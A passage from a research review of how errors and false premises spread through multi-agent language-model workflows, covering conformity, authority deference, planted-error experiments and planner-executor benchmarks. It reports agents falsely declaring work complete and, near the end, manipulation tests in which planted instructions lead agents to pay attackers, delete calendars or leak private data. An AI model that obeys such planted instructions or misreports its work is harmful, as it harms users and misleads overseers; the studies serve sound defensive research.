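|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| The change is present | 49% | 38% |

A false report of success therefore caused a drop of 17 percentage points, and a false report of failure caused a drop of 11. The receiving model was writing code that could query the applications, so it had a source of information besides the false report. Only the failure message explicitly said that no data had changed, which may account for some of the difference between the two drops.

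In this experiment, one model takes over another's record in a real handoff, so the result applies fairly directly to workflows. The mismatch also occurs when no experimenter introduces it. In a second set of tasks, agents looked up values to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan. Of 1,074 runs in which the agent declared itself finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the agent's own history recorded as successfully set.

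Specific evidence can make an agent reconsider. When Pakhomov and colleagues added a note identifying the wrong value and giving the right one, the next model got 66% of the remaining values right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) similarly found that, for coding agents that had misunderstood a request, naming the failing tests once achieved as much as about three rounds of telling the agent that its work had failed. A reviewer that writes "the policy allows 30 days" is therefore likely to help an executor more than one that writes "check this again".

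### False presuppositions in questions

The question "How many orders fall within the 90-day refund period?" presupposes that there is a 90-day refund period. A model can count the orders correctly from their dates and still pass on a false premise. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested several small models and the larger Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of questions, some with true presuppositions and some with false ones. When the models simply answered, they rarely rejected a false presupposition.

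The same researchers also gave models the presuppositions as separate statements and asked whether each was true. On simple facts drawn from Wikidata, a public database, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92% of the false statements and accepted 74% of the true ones without consulting any documents. A model that doesn't object to a false presupposition while answering a question may therefore still have the knowledge to reject it when asked directly.

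The wording of a question also matters. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work on health questions, in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. All these tests use single models outside any workflow. An executor receives instructions instead of questions and is often told not to use its own knowledge, so it probably challenges false premises no more often than these models did. General knowledge also would not help it check a particular shop's refund period.

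### Agreement with other agents

Studies of conformity test whether a model gives up its own answer when other agents disagree. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions with five ways for agents to interact. Later studies measured what happens when the other agents are right as well as when they are wrong.

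*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Hussain and Nielbo asked 23 open-weight models questions from MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (difficult science) and SimpleQA (short facts). They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, this time after showing it scripted answers from other models. The table gives the percentage of these correct answers that the model replaced with the others' wrong answer.

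| What the other models say | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model gives a wrong answer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| A majority gives a wrong answer, one gives the right one | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four models give the same wrong answer | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| The same, expressed with great certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| The same, with a short reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that models had kept after seeing one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Within MMLU, models conformed more in subjects where they were less accurate (a correlation of −0.92 across 57 subjects). Model size made no measurable difference.

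A single planner most resembles the single wrong peer in the table. An executor usually reads the plan before forming its own view, so it has no earlier answer to keep. The refund period is closest to a SimpleQA question, because it can't be worked out by reasoning. An executor may therefore adopt a planner's false fact more often than the 42.5% in the table. But the models tested had between 14 and 70 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, and an executor with tools can look things up.

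Researchers disagree on whether wrong peers have more influence than right ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the answers of six scripted peers. The models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all six peers were wrong, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six were right. Hussain and Nielbo tested larger models and found that right peers had more influence on all three question sets. On MMLU, for example, right peers corrected 59.6% of wrong answers, while wrong peers overturned 22.8% of correct ones.

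Models also varied widely around these averages. When six peers were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4%. A developer would therefore need to test the model they use as the executor before assuming that it corrects more plans than it spoils.

### The speaker's authority

A planner also has a position in the workflow, and models respond to a speaker's status. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters wrong hints on medical questions. The models deferred more when the hint was attributed to a more expert source, and step-by-step reasoning only partly reversed the effect. Larger models seem less sensitive to status. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), status affected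 persuasion less in GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B than in small models, but still had an effect.

A title alone may have only a small effect. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, models abandoned 20.6% of their correct answers when one of six divided peers had a title such as team leader, compared with 15.6% when none did. Making all six peers wrong had a much larger effect.

Ma and colleagues found a much larger effect in the outage workflow, where they changed the identity of the colleague who blamed the supplier but kept the claim the same. Reviewers blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern, and in 20% when it was a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating. They opened evidence in 117 of 120 runs with the intern and 94 of 120 with the vice-president. Reviewers almost never published a conclusion that contradicted their private assessment,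 so those who blamed the supplier had mostly failed to investigate rather than hidden a disagreement.

To separate the effect of job title from that of power, Ma and colleagues ran 48 more tests with three models. Adding power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points whether the colleague was a vice-president or an engineer, while the higher title alone did not increase errors. With so few runs, the effect of power could still be chance ($p = 0.07$). The power condition also added a career penalty for opening restricted records, so it penalised checking as well as giving the speaker authority. Instructions that penalise delay or extra tool calls similarly penalise an executor for checking, even when the planner has no impressive title.

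In *Belief in Authority* (2026), agents with authoritative roles tended to keep their positions, while agents playing ordinary members of the public gave way easily. A planner with an expert's role might therefore resist a correction it should accept from the executor in a looping workflow, although the experiment used conversations between evaluators, not plans.

### Errors already in the context

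Earlier mistakes can make new ones more likely. Zhang and colleagues described an early form of this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect with a task so simple that planning and knowledge could not be the problem. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

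Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an inherited wrong total did not count against it. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The drop therefore came from new errors accumulating rather than old ones persisting.

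Larger models had the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with more than 600 billion parameters each, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but became less accurate as the history contained more errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, which may explain the difference. Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

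An executor is mainly at risk in long runs and in loops that keep its own history. If it receives a new plan in an otherwise empty context, it has no earlier errors of its own to imitate. Sinha and colleagues' task also differs from real work because it has one correct action at every turn. They examined annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled this imitation of earlier errors, but they identified these cases by hand and could not isolate the cause.

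Removing old errors from the context helped in the adding task, where keeping only the most recent turns improved accuracy, but it can fail when the mistake has changed something outside the context. In Pakhomov and colleagues' grid task, rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value reduced the next model's success on the remaining values from 50% to 44%. The grid still contained the wrong value, but the edited history no longer showed it. Deleting a failed step can also lead an agent to repeat it. As *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) explains, a model that chooses its actions deterministically will take the same action again if it receives the same context.

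Having already corrected an error may help an agent recover from a later one of the same type. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from 76% of later errors that were of the same type as one they had already corrected, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type and 56.8% overall. This does not prove that the earlier recovery caused the later one, because some types of error may be easier to fix. It is consistent with the benefit of Pakhomov and colleagues' corrective note, since in both cases the context contains the error and its correction.

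### Challenging correct plans too often

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found that a model that questions more premises also questions more true ones, and this held for nearly all the models and methods they tested. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96 of 100 false statements about cancer but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. On the simpler Wikidata facts, it rejected 94% of the false statements and accepted 76% of the true ones.

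The share of challenges that are mistaken depends on how many premises are false. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen examined 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13%. If 130 of 1,000 premises were false and a checker had Gemini's error rates on the cancer statements, it would challenge about 125 of the false premises and about 600 of the true ones, so about five out of six challenges would be mistaken. When they weighted their test results by the 13% figure, simply answering the question scored best overall, even though it missed most false presuppositions.

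Showing a checker more of an agent's work can make it wrongly reject more correct recommendations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave models correct recommendations along with increasingly detailed records of how an agent had reached them. The most detailed records included a flawed attempt at verification. Wrongful rejections rose from 58% with no record to 96% with the most detailed one for Qwen3-Next-80B, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Opus models. Some of these rejections are understandable, since a flawed verification is a reasonable ground for suspicion. The result still matters for workflows that give reviewers a full history to make up for missing evidence.

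Hussain and Nielbo measured the same trade-off for models under pressure from peers. They define resistance as the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are right. Five prompting methods that asked for an immediate answer reduced receptivity on MMLU whenever they increased resistance. The strongest, Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for pressure from users, between a model that gives up a right answer without new evidence and one that corrects a wrong answer when evidence arrives.

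Suppose these MMLU changes applied to an executor that is right 80% of the time on its own and an independent planner that is right 95% of the time. In 1,000 runs, only the executor would be right in 40 and only the planner in 190. The reflection prompt would save about 3 correct answers in the 40 runs and lose about 29 corrections in the 190. If the planner were right only half the time, the prompt would save about 32 answers and lose about 15 corrections. An instruction to distrust the plan is therefore worthwhile only when the planner is unreliable or there is a substantial chance that someone has manipulated it.

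Asking models to reason before answering was the only method that improved both measures, and it did so only in subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer. In those subjects, Hussain and Nielbo found that resistance rose by 7.2 percentage points and receptivity by 9.6. Neither changed significantly in subjects that depend on recall. An executor can therefore use reasoning to check whether the amounts in a plan add up, but not whether the plan gives a shop's refund period correctly. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up the answer would improve both measures on questions that depend on recall, but they did not test this.

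## Experiments that plant a factual error early in a workflow

In most of the experiments above, a single model received a false statement and either accepted or rejected it. To see how far a false statement spreads through a workflow, researchers plant one at a chosen point, let the agents work as usual, and check every later output for it. In the refund run, they would write "the refund period is 90 days" into the planner's message and count how many of the other three agents rely on it.

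The researchers choose the error and where it enters, so they can show that it caused what followed. If the executor pays 300 customers when the false sentence is in the plan and 100 when it is not, the sentence caused the 200 extra payments. The researchers can also measure how fast the error spreads by recording the agents' outputs in order.

These experiments don't measure how often such errors arise on their own, because the researchers plant one in every run. Suppose every planted error reaches the final result in workflow A, but only 30% do in workflow B. If A's planner makes such an error in 1% of ordinary runs and B's planner in 20%, A delivers a wrong result 1% of the time and B 6% of the time. The outcome also depends on which error the researchers choose. A planted refund period of 900 days would probably not spread as far as one of 90 days.

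An early study of this kind, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), measured how errors damaged the final result. It introduced mistakes into agents' responses in six systems and four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one agent sits above two others that exchange messages with each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other arrangements tested. Letting agents challenge each other's outputs and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. Because the faulty agents made mistakes frequently, the losses reflect both old errors that persisted and new ones that accumulated. Later experiments separate the two by following a single false claim.

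### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues, whose propagation equations appeared earlier, also planted an error in six software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it at the start of the first agent's standing instructions. At each step, they counted an agent as having adopted the notice if its output incorporated or relied on it, but not if the agent explicitly rejected it.

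| Framework | Arrangement | Agents | What the reviewer reads | Final share of agents adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | Work produced earlier in the chain | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | The requirements, the design and the code | 100% |
| LangGraph | Hub and workers | 4 | Checking work that the supervisor passes to it | 100% |
| CrewAI | Hub and workers | 4 | The manager's instructions, but not the other workers' messages | 100% |
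| AutoGen | Shared conversation | 3 | The whole conversation | 100% |
| CAMEL | Shared conversation | 3 | The whole conversation | 100% |

The arrangement of the agents determined how fast the notice spread. In the chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In the hub frameworks, it spread to the workers as soon as the hub adopted it, and coverage in LangGraph was high by the second step. In the shared conversations, it reached everyone within three steps.

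LangChain's average has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With only four agents per run, this suggests that the notice reached every agent in most runs and stopped early in a few. The other five frameworks showed no variation, but Xie and colleagues do not report the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 100% figure is.

Every framework in the table had a reviewer, and in five of them the reviewer adopted the notice along with the other agents. The reviewers read different amounts of the team's work, but as Xie and colleagues describe the set-ups, none had a separate record of where the data was. The reviewer in the refund run had the same problem, because it checked the payments against the planner's own 90-day limit. The experiment shows that calling an agent a reviewer is not enough to stop an error, but it did not test a reviewer with independent evidence.

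#### Errors that start with the hub or with a worker

Xie and colleagues compared an error planted in the hub with one planted in a worker in two hub frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. The error reached 100% in both frameworks when it started in the hub, but 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started in a worker.

The figures for workers are surprisingly low. If they are shares of agents, as in the main experiment, even the worker with the planted error often did not adopt it, since one agent makes up 25% of a team of four. Some workers may never have had a turn, because a LangGraph worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it. The gap between the hub and worker figures may therefore overstate how well a hub filters out its workers' mistakes.

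Even so, the result matters for planners that direct the run as it proceeds, because they are the hub. A false premise in such a planner's instructions reaches every worker directly, whereas a retriever's false finding must first get past the planner.

#### Errors corrected late

Xie and colleagues also varied when they corrected the error. When they stepped in at step 2, the workflow had produced 1.0 rounds of material containing the error, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They use the term "consensus inertia" for a team's increasing resistance to correction as its members build on the error.

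The measurement counts only the faulty material that existed before the correction, so it shows how much work someone would have to find and redo. It doesn't measure resistance to correction, because the amount of faulty material would grow over time even if every agent accepted the correction at once. To measure resistance, an experimenter would have to count how many agents still relied on the claim after the correction.

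#### False claims that arrive as messages

The 100% figure applies to an error in an agent's standing instructions. In separate tests, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a single message at the start of a task and checked whether it affected the final output. The tasks covered data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, and they ran each combination of framework, kind of task and wording 60 times.

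When the message simply stated the claim, the claim affected the final output in about 12% of runs or fewer, except in MetaGPT's mathematics tasks, where it did so in 46.7%. When the message presented the same kind of claim as an official requirement, with phrases such as "per company policy", the claim affected 85% to 100% of final outputs in five of the frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. Presenting the claim as an urgent security warning had a similar effect.

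CrewAI therefore passed the planted notice to every agent in the main experiment but resisted about half of the disguised messages. The two tests differ in the claim, the point of entry and the measure, so comparing them can't explain why the results differ. Within the message tests, though, the wording made a large difference, which fits the earlier finding that models defer to authority. A planner's false premise usually reaches the executor as part of an instruction, so it probably behaves more like the official-sounding messages than the plain ones.

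### A hallucination score that falls along the chain

The notice in Xie and colleagues' experiment spread to nearly every agent, but Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade* that later agents reduced errors. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, and evaluated all 1,250 responses. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B and wrote on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written, then produced an updated response. In these main runs, the models made the errors themselves.

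#### How the score works

Jamshidi and colleagues split each response into separate factual claims and gave each claim $j$ a score $h_j$ between 0 (supported) and 1 (hallucinated). The score of a response with $n$ claims is the average:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j.$$

They calculated this average in two ways. For $H_{\text{rule}}$, a program compared each claim with a list of verified facts and with known patterns of hallucination. For $H_{\text{LLM}}$, a language model estimated how likely each claim was to be false or unsupported. The final score combines them:

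$$H = w\,H_{\text{rule}} + (1-w)\,H_{\text{LLM}}.$$

The weight $w$ is larger when the claims consistently resemble verified facts, which could cause trouble with errors like the one in the refund run. The program might treat "the refund period is 90 days" as well supported because it closely resembles "the refund period is 30 days". The resemblance would also raise $w$ and reduce the influence of the language model, which might have detected the wrong number.

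To measure change along a chain, Jamshidi and colleagues divide the last agent's score by the first agent's:

$$A = \frac{H_{\text{last}}}{H_{\text{first}}}.$$

They call this ratio the amplification factor. A value below 1 means the average score fell. The ratio does not track any one error, so it does not measure amplification in the sense used earlier.

#### The main result and its cost

| | Two agents | Three agents |
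|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, first agent | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| Hallucination score, last agent | 0.345 | 0.272 |
| Ratio of last to first | 0.837 | 0.644 |
| Factual accuracy, first agent | 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Factual accuracy, last agent | 0.790 | 0.769 |

The hallucination score fell by about a third over three agents, but factual accuracy also fell slightly. Jamshidi and colleagues define accuracy as agreement between the claims and the verified facts. They attribute the decline in accuracy to later agents removing or distorting true details while cleaning up the text.

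A single model with access to retrieved documents was more accurate than the chain but had a higher hallucination score. The paper gives two sets of figures for this comparison. The single model's accuracy was 0.798 and its hallucination score was 0.333 in one set, and they were 0.815 and 0.352 in the other. The chain's final accuracy was 0.769 in both.

The topic mattered about as much as the number of agents. The hallucination score, averaged over all positions in the chain, was 0.265 for photosynthesis and 0.487 for black holes.

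#### What happened to individual claims

In a separate recovery analysis, Jamshidi and colleagues matched each claim with the most similar claim in the next agent's response and recorded what had changed.

| Change from one agent to the next | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| False claim weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| False claim preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% |
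| False claim made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Claim changed in meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Correction was the most common outcome, but the false claim stayed in the text, whether weakened, unchanged or worse, in just over half of cases at the first handoff and about 44% at the second. If the two handoffs were independent, about a quarter of the first agent's false claims would remain in some form at the end. They probably are not independent, so the true share is likely to be higher.

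The design also includes chains in which the researchers inserted controlled factual errors into early responses, but they report no separate results for those runs. The percentages above therefore should not be taken as recovery rates for planted errors.

#### Whether the models or the chain caused the fall

The order of the models complicates the main result. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for first agents, and Llama's exactly matches the average for third agents, so GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first and Llama always third. If Llama writes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent corrected another.

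Jamshidi and colleagues also ran three-agent chains in all six possible orders and found that the final score depended on which model went last. It was 0.263 or 0.271 with Llama last, 0.286 or 0.304 with DeepSeek last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last.

Ending with a different model may not explain the whole drop of 0.15 in the main three-agent runs. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and about 0.33 when it went last, so roughly 0.09 of the drop may come from working on other agents' drafts. A single model also scored lower when it revised its own answer (0.371) than when it made a single attempt (0.418).

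### How one error can survive while the average improves

Xie and colleagues followed only one claim in the text, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in each response.

Suppose three agents work in turn on a briefing about the shop's refunds, and the first draft makes ten claims. Someone has planted the claim that the refund period is 90 days, and the first agent has also invented three minor details. Each false claim scores 1 and each true claim scores 0. The second agent corrects one of the invented details. The third corrects another and drops two true claims to shorten the text.

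| Agent | Claims | False claims | Average score | 90-day claim present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Second | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Third | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | Yes |

The last score is 0.625 times the first, close to the ratio of 0.644 in *Hallucination Cascade*. By Xie and colleagues' measure, the planted error's coverage is 100% because all three agents have adopted it. An executor that acted on the final briefing would still make the 200 wrong payments. The average weights the refund period the same as any other detail, although only the refund period determines who gets paid.

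Conversely, if the third agent corrected the refund period but invented three harmless details, the average would get worse even though the payments would be right.

The agents in the two papers also had different opportunities to correct an error. In *Hallucination Cascade*, each agent sees the original question and all earlier responses, so it can compare the latest draft with the question and earlier versions. In the pipelines that *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes, each agent receives only the previous agent's text.

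Seeing the whole history is not enough to stop an error, though. The agents in AutoGen and CAMEL also shared one conversation, and all of them adopted Xie and colleagues' notice. The agents' existing knowledge may have mattered more. Any of the three models in *Hallucination Cascade* could use its training to correct a mistake about photosynthesis, but training would not reveal whether a particular project had moved its data. It would not reveal a shop's refund period either, and neither would repeating the manager's request to every agent.

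Jamshidi and colleagues also gave their agents a different kind of task from those in a chain such as MetaGPT's. Each agent improved the same text, which gave it a reason to question what was there. In MetaGPT, the architect designs from the requirements and the engineer writes code from the design, so each has less reason to look for mistakes in the earlier work.

Some agents also ignore evidence they already have. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) points out that earlier studies showed that errors spread but did not explain why they persist when the next agent has enough evidence to correct them. To find out why, an experimenter would have to plant the same claim with and without the contrary evidence in the next agent's context, then track it.

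### When a judge mistakes a report of an error for the error

Planted errors can be hard to count because an agent may mention a false claim to warn others about it. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found that counting such warnings as hallucinations had reversed the meaning of an earlier result from the same project.

In that project, a planner, a booking agent and an adviser wrote a travel plan together. Rodrigues gave the booking agent a wrong destination and told it to report that destination in every update. The adviser's instructions also contained weather for the wrong month, and the planner's context covered only part of the trip. The agents exchanged no messages in one condition, while in another, called full broadcast, each agent received everything the other two wrote.

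A language model then judged the outputs against six facts, such as the destination, the airport and the dates, with instructions to flag any statement incompatible with a fact. The share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with full broadcast, and Rodrigues took this to mean that the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates.

The judge could not distinguish outputs that adopted the planted error from outputs that only mentioned it. It flagged an output such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" because it contained the wrong city, even though the agent had noticed the error and kept the right destination.

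#### Before and after re-scoring

Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel the saved outputs. For each fact, each model labeled whether the output stated a wrong value as fact, attributed a wrong value to someone else, stated the right value, or did not address the fact. Rodrigues used the label that at least two models chose.

| Measure | No messages | Full broadcast | Change |
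|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, any incompatible statement | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges, wrong value asserted or attributed | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges, wrong value only attributed | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| New judges, wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The new judges found a rise much like the original one when they counted every mention. Counting only assertions, they found a decrease of 0.021, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004).

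The calculation behind the original result shows how misleading a count of mentions can be. The booking agent's teammates wrote five of the eight outputs judged in each trial, and the wrong destination affected two of the six facts, the city and the airport. If every teammate mentioned both wrong values every time, the rate would rise by

$$\frac{5}{8} \times \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.208.$$

None of the 50 outputs by teammates under full broadcast asserted the wrong destination. Forty-nine attributed it to another agent or source, and one gave only the right destination. The actual rise on those two facts was still 0.204, which made the error appear to have spread almost as far as it could.

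Nearly all the false assertions came from the booking agent, which was following its instructions. It asserted the wrong destination in 96% of its outputs when it worked alone and in 80% when it could read its teammates' messages. In the other 20%, it reported the conflict. Communication may therefore have slightly reduced the error at its source.

Rodrigues withdrew the claim that broadcasting spreads errors. An even earlier version of the study had reported a rise from 0.492 to 0.658, but Rodrigues had saved only the judge's summaries of those runs, not the outputs, and so could not re-score the runs.

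#### How far the correction goes

The re-scoring does not rule out that agents sometimes adopt a teammate's error. It includes only 10 trials with full broadcast, and no person has checked the new labels. Llama teammates asserted the wrong destination in 2 of 40 outputs. The teammates also knew the right destination from the task and had instructions to flag discrepancies, while the retriever in the refund run had neither advantage.

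A further set of trials, with 40 in each condition, had mixed results. Full broadcast lowered the rate of outputs asserting a wrong value by 0.051 when Rodrigues required two Claude models to agree on that judgment, but raised it by 0.016 when either model's judgment was enough. Removing the instructions to report conflicts did not stop agents from attributing wrong values to their teammates.

The effect was larger with a stronger model. With Claude Opus 5.5 as both agents and judge, full broadcast cut the rate of asserted wrong values from 0.156 to 0.018, while the rate of mentioned wrong values rose from 0.345 to 0.573 in the same trials. Counting mentions would have indicated a serious spread of errors, even though the agents had almost stopped asserting wrong values. Each condition had only 16 trials, but scoring by a second judge, Claude Fable 5.1, showed the same pattern.

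Xie and colleagues partly avoided counting mere mentions of the planted notice as adoption by excluding outputs that explicitly rejected it. An agent that neutrally wrote "according to the architect, the data has moved" might still have counted as an adopter. In *Hallucination Cascade*, the judge model has no category for an error that an agent quotes to correct it. If later agents often quoted earlier errors this way, their error scores would be too high, and errors would have fallen by more than the paper reports.

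#### Influence that leaves no mention

A count of mentions can also miss errors. In the refund run, the retriever returns 300 orders chosen entirely by the 90-day limit but never writes "90 days". Xie and colleagues' definition of adoption covers this case because it includes outputs that rely on a claim without repeating it.

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) provides evidence of such silent influence. The experiment added a coordinated set of real social media comments to the material that agents used to judge a series of cases, and compared each judgment with the one from a matched run without the comments. The comments shifted the judgments of the agent that read them, and comments with the opposite slant shifted them the other way. Later agents in the chain were also affected, even though the agents almost never restated the comments' claims.

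Hiding the comments from the later agents reduced the shift by 54% over two handoffs. The remaining influence must have come through the first agent's own conclusions. The comments were opinions rather than a single false fact, so a planner's mistaken premise may have a larger or smaller effect. Comparing matched runs revealed the shift, but searching the transcripts for the planted claims would have found almost nothing.

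## Experiments with weak and manipulated planners

Researchers test how much a workflow depends on its planner by either giving the planner's job to a weaker model or tampering with what the planner reads. *PEAR*, the benchmark whose planner and executor instructions appeared earlier, does both. Dong and colleagues adapted its 84 user tasks from an existing test for agents: 14 in banking, 17 in office chat, 20 in travel, and 33 in email, calendars and files. In one task, the system must look up a hotel's rating and book a room if the rating is above 4.

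Dong and colleagues tested 23 pairs of models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, all released in 2025 or earlier, and ran each pair through the tasks five times. In each run, the planner sends a plan to the executor, reads the results and can then plan again. After the run, a program checks the final answer and the state of the simulated accounts.

### A weaker planner or a weaker executor

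With Gemini 2.0 Flash as both planner and executor, the workflow completed 30% of the tasks. Replacing only the executor with a better model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, raised success to just 34%. Replacing only the planner with a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised it to 49%. Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner limits the whole system and that a better executor cannot make up for it.

Comparing 34% with 49% exaggerates the difference between the roles, because the strong planner was a more capable model than the strong executor. Each column of the table below uses the same two models in both roles. The stronger and weaker models are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash in one column, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano in the other.

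| Planner | Executor | Gemini, tasks completed | GPT, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Stronger | 64% | 70% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 41% | 72% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 34% | 49% |
| Weaker | Weaker | 30% | 58% |

In the GPT family, weakening the planner lowered performance by 21 percentage points, while weakening the executor made no real difference. In the Gemini family, weakening the planner lowered performance by 31 points, and weakening the executor lowered it by 24. Starting from two weak Gemini models, a better executor added 4 points and a better planner added 11, but replacing both added 35, so most of the gain came from improving the two together.

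The GPT-5-nano planner did worse with the stronger executor than with the weaker one. Dong and colleagues do not explain this, but a stronger executor may follow a bad plan more faithfully. That would fit the earlier finding from *From Plan to Action* that a coding agent did worse with a poor plan than with none.

The other two families add little support. The four DeepSeek pairs all completed between 75% and 79% of the tasks, whichever model did the planning, and no Claude pair combined a weaker planner with a stronger executor. The evidence that the planner matters more therefore comes mainly from two weak models. The design also favours that result, because the planner writes the exact steps and arguments and the executor has to follow them. A workflow that let the executor question the plan would probably depend less on the planner.

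A weak planner also differs from a planner with one false premise. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) compared three planner models and found that the stronger ones wrote faulty plans much less often. A strong model then played a user giving feedback on 51 faulty plans by the weakest planner, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Feedback on a selected part of the plan repaired almost none of them. Feedback on the whole plan worked better, but it also failed on questions that needed several linked calculations.

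This was partly because the faults were often spread across the plan. The plan in the refund run has only one false sentence, which is easier to repair once found but may be harder to notice because the rest of the plan is sound.

### Memory

Memory in *PEAR* is a record of earlier steps in the same task. Dong and colleagues tested nine pairs of models with four memory setups: no memory, memory for the planner only, a separate memory for each agent, and one shared memory. Giving the planner a memory raised the success rate in all nine pairs, by 11 to 34 percentage points. For example, with GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-mini as executor, it rose from 70% to 87%.

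Giving the executor its own memory in addition to the planner's changed success by less than 5 points in seven of the nine pairs. In the other two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, success rose by about 10 points, so the paper's claim that executor memory makes no difference is too strong. Dong and colleagues never gave a memory to the executor alone, so their results do not show how much it would help when the planner has no memory.

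The benefit to the planner makes sense, because without memory of its last plan it cannot tell which steps remain or whether a result contradicts its assumptions. But the same record could also expose the planner to a false premise in every round. The memory tests used only unmanipulated tasks, so they do not measure this risk.

### Harmful instructions at different points

For the manipulation tests, Dong and colleagues planted harmful instructions while the system worked on an ordinary user task. Some instructions called for a harmful action, such as setting up payments to the attacker or deleting the user's calendar events, and others called for leaking private information. The researchers paired every user task with ten instructions of each type, for 1,680 combinations, and ran each combination three times for each point of entry. A program checked whether the harmful action or leak had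 taken place. The table shows the results for harmful actions.

| Where the content entered | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's initial input | 82% | 89% |
| Planner's message to the executor | 61% | 85% |
| Executor's report to the planner | 76% | 78% |
| Planner's standing instructions | 84% | 85% |
| Executor's standing instructions | 71% | 85% |

In the GPT system, attacks that added content to the planner's input succeeded far more often than attacks that added it to the message to the executor. The gap was much smaller in the Gemini system, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers altered the agents' standing instructions instead (85.20% for the planner, 85.18% for the executor). But for leaks of private information, altering the Gemini planner's standing instructions succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 63% for the executor's.

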